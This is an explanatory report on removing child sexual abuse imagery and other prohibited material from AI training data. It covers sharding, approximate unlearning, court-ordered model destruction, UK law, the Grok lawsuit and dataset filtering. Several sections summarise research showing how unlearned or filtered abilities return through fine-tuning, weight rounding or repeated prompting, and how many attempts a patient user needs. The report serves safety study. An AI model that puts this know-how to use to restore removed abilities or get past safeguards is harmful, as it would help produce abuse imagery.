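| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

A developer can reduce retraining a little by saving up removal requests and handling them together. Handling 20 requests one at a time takes 20 small retrainings, which together use as much computation as one full retraining. Handling all 20 together is expected to take 64% of that computation.

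This suits a company that gets an occasional erasure request, but it is nearly useless for cleaning abuse imagery out of a web-scale dataset. The 2,236 links that LAION removed from its dataset would almost certainly have been spread across all 20 shards, so the developer would have had to retrain every one. The developer could reduce the retraining by putting the riskiest sources, such as pornography sites, in one or two shards before training. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest something similar for data from people especially likely to request erasure.

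The measured gains were also modest. Compared with retraining from scratch, sharding and slicing made deletion 4.63 times faster for a model trained on shopping records, 2.45 times faster for one trained to recognize house numbers, and 1.36 times faster for one trained on ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task. Even if nobody asks for a deletion, each sub-model is usually weaker than one model trained on everything, because it learns from only a twentieth of the data. Voting works for a system that chooses between labels, but it is unclear how it would combine pictures from 20 image generators.

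As a compromise for language models, Shi and colleagues trained separate modules on different owners' data and joined them to a shared base model, so that an owner who changes their mind can have their module removed (*FlexOlmo*, 2025). This removes only data confined to that module, not an illegal image or forum post that was used to train the shared base.

All of this has to happen before training. A company with an ordinary model can't shard it afterwards.

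### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts the weights directly. The simplest version turns round the training step from the beginning of this subject:

new weights = old weights + η × g(picture, old weights)

The plus sign moves the weights in the direction that increases the model's error on the picture. Because of all the training since, that isn't the same as undoing the original step. If the developer pushes too far, the model gets worse at everything else as well. Most methods therefore pursue two aims at once, by searching for weights that make this quantity small:

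error on the data to keep − λ × error on the data to forget

The number λ sets how hard the method pushes the model to forget. A developer can often run such a procedure in hours, on a tiny fraction of the machines that trained the model. But the formula doesn't require the result to resemble a model trained without the picture, so a model can score well by learning not to output information it still stores.

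Abuse imagery also raises a legal problem, because the developer needs the picture to compute g(picture, old weights) and may have no legal protection for taking it out of its preservation store. Some methods for image generators avoid this by working from a written description of the concept, but they target a whole category and may not remove a particular photograph the model has memorised.

### How much comes back

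Deeb and Roger (2024) ran the most informative test of unlearning, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They had models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The facts were independent, so retraining on some could hardly have taught the models the rest. Yet on the facts left out of retraining, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the information must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

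*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) reports a similar result for dangerous knowledge. Further training on ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject restored most of the knowledge that one leading method had appeared to remove.

Unlearned knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. People routinely compress a model by rounding its weights so that it will run on a smaller computer. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, but after heavy rounding they had 83% of it. This is probably because these methods barely change the weights, so many of them round to the same values as they would have before unlearning.

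Those experiments used language models, but *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar et al., 2024) reports the same weakness in image generators, where further training on unrelated pictures can bring back a concept that a developer had erased. All these results come from particular methods tested on fairly small models, and better methods may exist by now. Still, removal has failed in several different ways, so a developer who wants to tell a regulator that the material is gone should have to show more than outputs that don't contain it.

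Defenders of unlearning reply that it doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. They have a good point about closed models, because ordinary users can only send requests to such a model and can't retrain it or round its weights. If a filter misses one prohibited request in 100, and the unlearned model complies with one in five of those, then one prohibited request in 500 succeeds. This assumes the two safeguards fail independently. They probably don't, because an oddly worded request may get past both, but together they should still block more requests than either would alone.

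The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, because once one person has made the effort to restore the ability, they can publish the restored model for everyone else to download.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) describes one more promising approach, which is to have a model unlearn something, damage a copy of its weights with random noise, and then train the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. The copy learned the unlearned model's behaviour without the knowledge that unlearning had left hidden. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the best results resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That is a real saving, but it suggests that robust unlearning may need nearly as much compute as retraining.

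Courts may accept weaker evidence of removal than researchers would. The Munich court inferred that the model contained the lyrics from its answers to simple requests. If OpenAI changed the weights so that simple requests no longer worked, GEMA would have trouble proving that the model still contained any lyrics, even if a researcher could recover them within hours.

### Retraining and withdrawal

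Retraining from scratch avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, but the developer has to pay again for all of the training, including safety training, and for testing. The EDPB lists retraining as one way to correct unlawful training.

Training a new model on a cleaned dataset excludes only the material the developer found. If a developer finds half of the abuse images in its training set, its new model learns from the other half. The old model can also contaminate the new one, because developers often train models partly on text or pictures that earlier models produced, and these could include material the old model memorised.

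If the developer can't afford to retrain, it can withdraw the model. With a closed model, the company only has to stop running it and erase the weights and their backups. Withdrawing an open-weight model is harder because the company can't erase other people's copies. When David Thiel published the Stanford search of LAION-5B in 2023, he recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024 and described this to the Associated Press as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. By then the model was nearly two years old and a great many people had copies, and it was soon available again on the same site.

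### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest in requiring companies to destroy models. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits. The FTC used an early form of it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, and then in a series of settlements:

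- **Everalbum (2021).** This photo-storage company kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, and misled users about its use of face recognition. It had to delete those pictures and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.
- **WW and Kurbo (2022).** WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo that collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy both the data and any algorithms derived from it.
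- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain's face-recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The FTC banned the company from using such systems for surveillance for five years, and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.
- **Avast (2024).** The security company's subsidiary Jumpshot sold people's browsing histories. Avast had to delete the data and any products or algorithms that Jumpshot had derived from it.

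The FTC could rely on the fact that the company had built the model with data it had no right to use, and did not have to show that any of these models had memorised a face or a child's weight. Getty made much the same argument in London, that making a model unlawfully taints the model, and lost. The outcomes differed mostly because of the law each relied on. Getty had to show that the model met a statutory definition of a copy, while the FTC was negotiating remedies for unfair or deceptive conduct.

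This makes the remedy easy to apply but blunt. Everalbum's models were specialised products that a company could survive losing. The same wording applied to a general-purpose model could require a developer to destroy something worth hundreds of millions of dollars because a few thousand of its billions of training pictures came from an unlawful source. A company in that position would fight the order, but Everalbum, WW, Rite Aid and Avast all settled, so their cases don't show how a court would respond. In Europe, a regulator would first have to decide that destruction was proportionate.

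The orders do have one clear advantage over unlearning. A company that has deleted a model doesn't need to prove what was in it.

### Models built to produce abuse imagery

The UK's new offence will make some models illegal to keep. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

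"Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so model weights clearly qualify. The wording would probably also cover a small add-on file that changes how a general model behaves, since the file helps to create the images even though it can't produce one by itself. In England and Wales, the images covered include certain drawings and other non-photographic pictures as well as realistic ones.

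The law covers image generators "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse imagery. A company that trains a general image generator on two billion pictures has not made it for that use just because 500 of the pictures turn out to be illegal. But someone who downloads the generator and trains it further on abuse images so that it will produce more has adapted it. Anyone who keeps a copy of the adapted generator possesses an illegal one, unless they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, or that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A website that unknowingly hosts the file for a user is not liable if it removes the file promptly on finding out.

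The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says "This offence will not criminalise AI developers." It describes the targets as offenders who optimise existing models, some by training them on large amounts of abuse imagery and others on the likeness of a specific child. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page that linked to models of 128 named victims. The statute has no exemption for developers, and the defence of not knowing applies to possessing and supplying a generator but not to making one. An ordinary developer therefore relies on the offence being limited to models "for" creating abuse images. That is probably protection enough, although the Act doesn't spell out how a court should decide what a model is for. A developer that learns that offenders favour its general-purpose model, and continues to supply it, seems to remain outside the offence. The EU's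 AI Act would pose a greater legal risk to that developer, because it takes into account what a provider could reasonably foresee.

The Act provides no defence for a person who keeps an illegal generator but filters its outputs. People will have to delete such models, except for the police, the intelligence agencies, Ofcom and any testers whom ministers later authorise. The offence was still not in force in late August 2026.

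### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

A survivor of child sexual abuse, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California on 26 August 2026. It accuses Elon Musk's company xAI of training its general-purpose chatbot Grok on images of her abuse. Other people had already sued xAI over images that Grok produced, but Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained on It* describes this suit as the first to accuse the company of training on child sexual abuse material. None of the allegations has been proved.

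The complaint describes two ways the images could have reached the training set. xAI's terms treat anything posted on X as training material, and according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026), the plaintiff argues that Grok was therefore probably trained on any abuse imagery posted there over the past year. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, she also alleges that xAI trains Grok on the model's own abusive outputs. She is asking for damages and for injunctions against further images, on behalf of a class that she estimates at thousands of people.

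Neither xAI nor SpaceX, which acquired it in February, responded to requests for comment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*. In January, seven months before this suit, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. In July, in a case against one of its own users, xAI told a court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC during 2026, according to the filing quoted by Techdirt. Musk was talking about what Grok produced, and xAI's figures concern what users did with it, so neither is a response to the claim about training.

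The plaintiff has unusually good evidence that the images depict her. Photographs of her abuse have circulated for about 20 years, and child-protection organisations have hashes of them. Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used such hashes to identify AI-generated images of her on X. This links the new images to the old photographs, but it doesn't show that Grok learned from them. A user could have uploaded one of the old photographs and asked Grok to alter it, and the result might match in the same way.

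GEMA proved its case by typing requests into ChatGPT and reading the answers. Jane Doe's lawyers can't do that, since a successful test would create new abuse imagery of their client. They could ask the court to make xAI compare its training files with the hashes of her images. This would show whether known files were there without anyone generating or looking at a picture. But xAI would need to have kept the files or their hashes, and finding no match would not rule out altered copies.

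Stability AI faces a similar allegation in a separate class action in the same court. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says Stability trained its open-weight models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that others then built "nudify" apps on them. If the plaintiffs win, the court can order Stability to pay them and stop distributing the models.

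## Whether removal stops an image model from producing the material

Removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from a training set doesn't guarantee that an image model will be unable to produce it. An image generator can combine things it never saw together in training, and CSAM combines two subjects that appear separately in lawful pictures: children and adult sexual content. Even if Stability AI had deleted every abuse image before training its first Stable Diffusion models, people could probably still have used those models to make new abuse images.

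### Combining lawful concepts

Researchers call an image model's ability to combine concepts it learned separately composition. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives the harmless example of an avocado chair. A model that has learned from separate pictures what avocados and chairs look like can draw an avocado chair on request, even if its training set contained no pictures of one.

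Image models can combine learned features in new ways, but only within limits. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small generators on simple shapes, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. The models got better at combining features such as colour and shape when they were trained on more distinct combinations, which mattered more than the number of pictures. But they were poor at generating shapes outside the range of their training data. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed from 27 pixels upwards.

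If large generators behave in the same way, deleting one combination of concepts should achieve much less than deleting a whole concept. Results from simple shapes can't establish that they do. A web-scale training set contains pictures of children in many settings, so placing a child in a new setting would only require combining familiar concepts. A model trained on no pictures of children would have to extrapolate from adults.

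In a more realistic experiment, reported in *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model several times, each time with a different share of images that safety software had labelled unsafe. The unsafe category included nudity, sexual content and violence. Each version then made 10,000 pictures, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe output.

| Unsafe share of about 8 million training images | Unsafe share of outputs |
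|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe images that the software missed explain little of the 16.6% rate. When the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. They attribute much of the remainder to the model combining elements it learned from safe images. Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content.

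In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, the share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced a rate of 26.2% in a training set of 1 million and 20.6% in one of 8 million. The links that LAION removed from LAION-5B to address CSAM made up only about one in 2.6 million. Friedrich and colleagues tested no share nearly that small, and they warn that their results aren't evidence about illegal content, which they couldn't lawfully use. Still, it would be surprising if removing a few thousand pictures from billions did much to change what a model can draw.

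### Keeping children and adult content apart

Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and All Tech Is Human, a network for people who work on responsible technology, take composition into account in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). The guide tells developers to remove CSAM. It also tells those who release open models to make their best efforts not to train a model on both depictions of children and adult sexual content, though they can choose which to exclude. According to the guide, this should make deliberate misuse harder, including by people who train the model further, and make innocent requests less likely to produce abuse imagery.

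The advice also helps with abuse images that hash matching can't find because no list contains them. Every abuse image shows both a child and sexual content, so a perfect filter for either would remove these images too.

According to a progress report from Thorn, the companies that signed up to its principles committed only to "addressing the risk" of having both kinds of material in their training data, not to separating them. Civitai, a site where people share adapted models, reported that it had no training data to clean because it trains no models of its own.

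Stability AI had faced the same choice in 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" ("not safe for work", here meaning sexual material). The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and that some users objected. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the filter also "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, with a filter that still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes.

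*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats Stable Diffusion 2 as a success for filtering. It reports 186 adapted versions of the model tagged as adult on Civitai, compared with 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1, but acknowledges that other differences between the models may have contributed to the gap.

The raw counts probably overstate the filter's effect. Kamachee and colleagues also give the ratio of adult to other adapted versions, which was 0.20 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1. That implies roughly 930 non-adult versions of the newer model and 75,700 of the older one. Stable Diffusion 2 had about 1/200 as many adult versions as Stable Diffusion 1, but it also had only about 1/80 as many other versions, so people adapted it far less overall. The filter may have helped make Stable Diffusion 2 unpopular, since the model was worse at drawing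 people, but anyone who disliked it could keep using the old one. The counts therefore can't show that filtering reduced the total amount of misuse.

### Training a model without children

Stability AI had removed adult content from its training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children instead, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". An earlier team had removed all images of people from a training set and afterwards couldn't get the model to draw any, but few users would want a general-purpose generator that can't draw people.

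The researchers first tested more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children, including age-estimation software, models that answer questions about images, and caption searches. They used nearly 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures that showed children. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the others, so only about a third of the pictures it flagged showed a child. At that detection rate, a dataset of billions would still contain millions of pictures of children after filtering.

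The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, keeping the other training conditions as similar as possible. CC3M had about 2.3 million captioned web images, and LAION-Face had 34.3 million pictures in which software had detected a face.

Testing the models on abuse imagery would have been illegal, so the researchers used images of a child wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in. They reasoned that glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see them as a child. More than 1,100 paid raters judged the results.

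### Counting the attempts

Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The number of attempts needed is the smallest n for which this reaches a chosen level, here 95%. If one attempt in five succeeds, r = 0.2:

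1 − 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.945

1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.956

Thirteen attempts just miss 95%, so the answer is 14.

The filtered models needed 12 attempts when trained on CC3M and 9 when trained on LAION-Face. These counts imply that somewhat more than a fifth of attempts succeeded with CC3M and somewhat under a third with LAION-Face. When software refined the requests automatically, the attempts needed fell to 9 and 7, respectively.

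A filter has to be extremely good to stop a patient person with an open-weight model. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a user would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30,000 attempts. At five seconds each, a computer could finish them in less than two days.

Filtering had a larger effect on how old the children looked. Raters judged them to be about seven and a half on average in images from the unfiltered models and about 15 in images from the filtered ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences in style and quality, the gap was more than seven years, or about six and a half years when software had refined the requests.

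A fifteen-year-old is still a child under US law, so the older appearance doesn't make the filter a legal success. But the count of attempts understates how much harder it had become to depict a young child, because a picture of a seventeen-year-old counts as a success just as a picture of a toddler does.

### Restoring what the filter removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. When Creţu and colleagues trained the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children, most of the protection disappeared. The CC3M model then needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered version, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The children in the retrained models' images still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' images.

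Filtering also made no detectable difference to personalisation, which adapts a model to depict a particular person. This test was much smaller, with three children and five raters, so it could have missed a modest effect. The raters were all internal because the researchers thought it unethical to show the pictures to outsiders.

Even if a better detector removed all the illegal images from the training data, someone could still teach the model to produce such material through further training. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character released after the model was trained. None of their requests produced the character. After they trained the model on 200 pictures of it, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

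The failed requests are encouraging for closed models, whose users usually can't change the weights. If the filter is perfect, the model seems unable to produce the removed material for people who can only type requests. But it is easy to leave a cartoon character out by using data collected before the character existed, and no available detector comes close to removing images of children as completely.

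For open-weight models, the experiment weakens one of the main arguments for data cleaning, which is that users can't switch it off as they can an output filter. They can undo much of its effect with inexpensive further training. A developer that relies on cleaning to comply with the EU's AI Act would depend on regulators treating that training as a "significant technical modification".

Developers can also weaken the protection by accident. Friedrich and colleagues further trained their models on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had all rated safe. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, possibly because the model had become better at producing realistic pictures in general. A developer that tests a filtered model only before this further training could badly overestimate its safety.

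### Playgrounds and mothers

Creţu and colleagues' filter removed more than a quarter of each dataset, including many pictures of things that appear alongside children. The model trained on the filtered LAION-Face data had trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a visible face show a child. When prompted with "mother", the models trained on filtered data drew women who looked older, by about nine years for one dataset and twelve for the other. The LAION-Face model also drew mothers and women more often as paintings or in other stylised forms.

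Using a detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. On CC3M, for example, the model became worse at generating playgrounds. A larger dataset would contain more playground pictures after filtering, but a model that learned "mother" only from pictures without children would probably still produce skewed images of mothers.

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from their filtering. They removed different material from Creţu and colleagues, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Friedrich and colleagues also relied on overall quality scores, and the overall score Creţu and colleagues used mostly didn't reflect the damage to particular concepts.

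### From glasses to the real case

The glasses test may overstate how easily a filtered model could produce CSAM. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex. They also trained their models on many images of adults wearing glasses, which resembles a developer removing images of children but keeping adult sexual content. The test doesn't show what happens if a developer removes both, which should leave a model with much less to combine.

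The models were also small, used a dated design from 2022, and were trained on datasets hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a commercial one can be. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at full scale, because the same detector would miss more children in a larger dataset. They point out that the LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts than the CC3M model.

Another possible explanation for that difference is that the LAION-Face filter missed a larger share of the pictures showing children. Their estimates imply that about 2% of the pictures in the filtered LAION-Face dataset still showed a child, compared with about 0.6% in filtered CC3M. Friedrich and colleagues found that, above roughly a million images, the share of unsafe material mattered and the size of the dataset didn't. If the same is true of pictures of children, the larger remaining share is the main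 reason LAION-Face did worse, and a well-filtered billion-image dataset needn't do worse than CC3M.

Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their model and found almost no change in its unsafe rate, so model size may matter little. But across 17 open-weight generators released between 2022 and early 2026, they found that the rate rose by about six percentage points a year. More capable models may be better at following unsafe requests, so results from a 2022 design could understate the unsafe rate of current ones.

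### What filtering still achieves

Removing CSAM from training data protects known victims from having a model reproduce the images of their abuse, because a model can't memorise a picture it never trained on. This holds even if the model can still produce new material by combining concepts it learned from other pictures. The protection depends on finding every copy, and it doesn't cover pictures that users supply themselves.

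The evidence that removal reduces accidental output is weaker. Thorn expects that separating depictions of children from adult content in training data will reduce accidental abuse imagery. But Friedrich and colleagues found that however much unsafe material the training set contained, ordinary requests produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, which is close to the classifiers' error rate. Their test covered unsafe content in general, so it doesn't rule out a reduction in abuse imagery, which is much rarer.

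Filtering can also make misuse harder. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough further training can restore a missing ability, but argue that even modest obstacles reduce harm, because many people who make intimate deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this with online piracy, where removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11–14% even though determined users could still find pirated copies. Creţu and colleagues doubt that small obstacles deter people who seek CSAM, because they already break the law and share tools with one another. Both views are plausible, since a filter might stop a schoolboy from making a fake nude of a classmate but barely delay an organised abuse group.

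A company's statement that it filtered its training data shows little about how much the filtering hinders people from producing the material. Alibaba reported filtering sexual content from all the training data for its open-weight Wan 2.1 video model, but Kamachee and colleagues found that people used the Wan family disproportionately for such content. Alibaba didn't explain how its filter worked or answer the researchers' questions. For nine of the ten open-weight video models they examined, the developers had published nothing about filtering sexual material from the training data, although one said by email that it had done some.

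Like unlearning, filtering the training data is more useful for a closed model, because the provider can combine it with other safeguards. Suppose 23% of attempts on a filtered model would succeed, and the provider's output filter blocks 90% of the resulting pictures. The user's success rate falls to 2.3%, and the number of attempts needed rises from 12 to 129. By then the provider would have blocked about 27 pictures from that account, which is ample reason to suspend it. The user could spread the attempts over several accounts, but someone with a copy of the weights wouldn't need an account.

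## Whether removal weakens a model's ability to recognise and refuse

Removing prohibited material from the training set could make a model safer in one way but also make it worse at detecting and refusing such material, because both depend on some knowledge of what is prohibited. Almost all the evidence comes from language models and from text that researchers can lawfully hold, such as insults and biology papers.

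### Two hypotheses

According to the exposure hypothesis, a model can reject harmful material only if it has learned what such material is like. A forum moderator who has never seen a particular slur will approve a post containing it, and a model trained only on polite text might do the same. According to the ignorance hypothesis, a model that never learned the material is safer because it cannot reveal it, however a user words a request or alters the weights.

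| | Exposure hypothesis | Ignorance hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Removal makes the model worse at recognising the material | Removal may do this, but other software can do the recognising |
| Refusal | Removal makes it easier to get the model to comply | Compliance does little harm, because the model has nothing useful to give |
| Incapacity | Removal gives little lasting protection | Removal gives lasting protection, even against further training |

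The hypotheses differ most on refusal. Under the ignorance hypothesis, a model succeeds if it tries to help with a dangerous experiment and produces only nonsense. But if someone asks for an abusive message to send to a colleague, a clumsy attempt may hurt just as much as a skilful one.

### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained language models with 1.5 billion weights each on different versions of C4, a large collection of web text. They used software to score each document from 0 to 1 for toxicity (profanity, insults, threats and sexually explicit language) and removed every document above a threshold. They then measured how much toxic text each model produced and, after further training on labelled examples, how well it recognised toxic text. The changes below are relative to a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

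| Documents removed | Share of text kept | Recognition of toxic text | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −24% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +16% |

Filtering weakened the models' ability to recognise toxic text, as the exposure hypothesis predicts, but it reduced their toxic output far more. A developer could reasonably accept the middle threshold, which cut toxic output by a third and recognition by less than 2%.

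The loss was larger than average on difficult cases, the kind people write when they want to get abuse past moderation. On a set of hateful and harmless posts that people had written to fool classifiers, the strictest filter lowered the model's score from 84.2 to 75.6. On another test, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

The smaller amount of training text probably doesn't explain the loss. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed text that didn't resemble sources such as books and Wikipedia, they discarded more than half the collection, and recognition improved by 1.8%. The models had also trained on labelled examples before the test, so the losses remained even after a fairly serious attempt to teach them the task.

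### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added abusive content instead of removing it. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abusive content, from 0% to 25% of the training set. They trained two models, each with about a billion weights, on each mixture.

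They wanted to know whether the models had learned what toxicity is, as well as how they behaved. As a language model reads a sentence, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave their models 8,960 sentences that people had labelled as toxic or not, and recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence in 384 separate parts of the model, called attention heads. For each head they then fitted a linear probe, a very simple classifier that labels a sentence toxic if

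w · x + b > 0

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers chosen to separate the two groups as well as possible. They fitted each probe on four-fifths of the sentences and tested it on the rest. If such a simple rule works well, the head must already represent toxic and harmless sentences differently.

Probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than on one trained without any. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average, but more attention heads had unusually accurate probes, and developers can use those heads to control the model.

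Li and colleagues explain this through the way models store concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations, and a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers measured the overlap for a concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction of its own, and 1 means that it shares one with another concept. In a miniature model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to store, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is similarly entangled in a model trained on clean text, pushing the model away from toxicity would also push it away from unrelated things.

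To test this, they steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from the direction associated with toxicity as the models wrote. The scores below, from 0 to 100, show how toxic the models' continuations were on one standard set of prompts.

| | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

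The benefit peaked when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training set. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan posts. Conventional safety training also worked better on the models trained on 4chan posts. When models were trained to prefer one answer over another, toxicity was 27.5 for the 10% mixture and 38.9 for clean text. With simple training on good examples, the scores were almost the same, at 37.6 and 39.3.

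Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text considerably more than it damaged the clean model's. Weak steering of the 4chan model looks like the better choice, since it did little damage and still beat strong steering of the clean model on these prompts, though not on a second set.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the strongly steered clean model. This difference could easily be due to chance.

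These results support the exposure hypothesis for closed models, whose developers control the steering. They also point to a risk for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out and end up with a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

### Training on safe text alone

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested refusal more directly. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then taught every model to refuse harmful requests, after which all the models refused nearly every one. Further training often weakens refusals, even when the new data is harmless, so they next trained the models on mathematics problems and counted how many harmful requests succeeded.

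| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the models five percentage points worse at refusing. This is weak evidence that models need to see harmful text itself, because the difference is modest and training on only the safest text changes much besides the amount of harmful content. It is better evidence that models benefit from text *about* harm. One rewritten document began as a web page about a postcard of a lynching and became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. A model trained on that conversation still learns that lynchings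 happened and why people condemn them.

Maini and colleagues reduced the success rate further, to about 8%, by inserting a warning tag into unsafe passages during pretraining. That method requires keeping the passages. The rewritten texts and refusal dialogues also required harmful originals, which a language model converted into something more useful. A developer can use a racist web page in these ways but not an illegal photograph.

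*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports success in shaping how a model tends to behave by adding synthetic documents to its training data. The method does not obviously require the developer to filter the rest of the data, and it has only a marginal effect on general ability.

### Withholding dangerous biology

The best evidence for the ignorance hypothesis comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more lenient version used a classifier in the final stage to keep documents that the list had flagged unnecessarily. Filtering took less than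 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model answered about 44% correctly and the model with the more lenient filter about 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On a broad exam in other subjects, the filtered model scored 44.7% and the unfiltered one 45.7%.

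The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by the leading methods that developers apply after training. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid one of those methods, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

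A determined attacker could still do more training than the researchers did. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, but argue that finding good training material would be harder. The specialist dataset and tests they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, which is a real obstacle for an amateur but not for a government.

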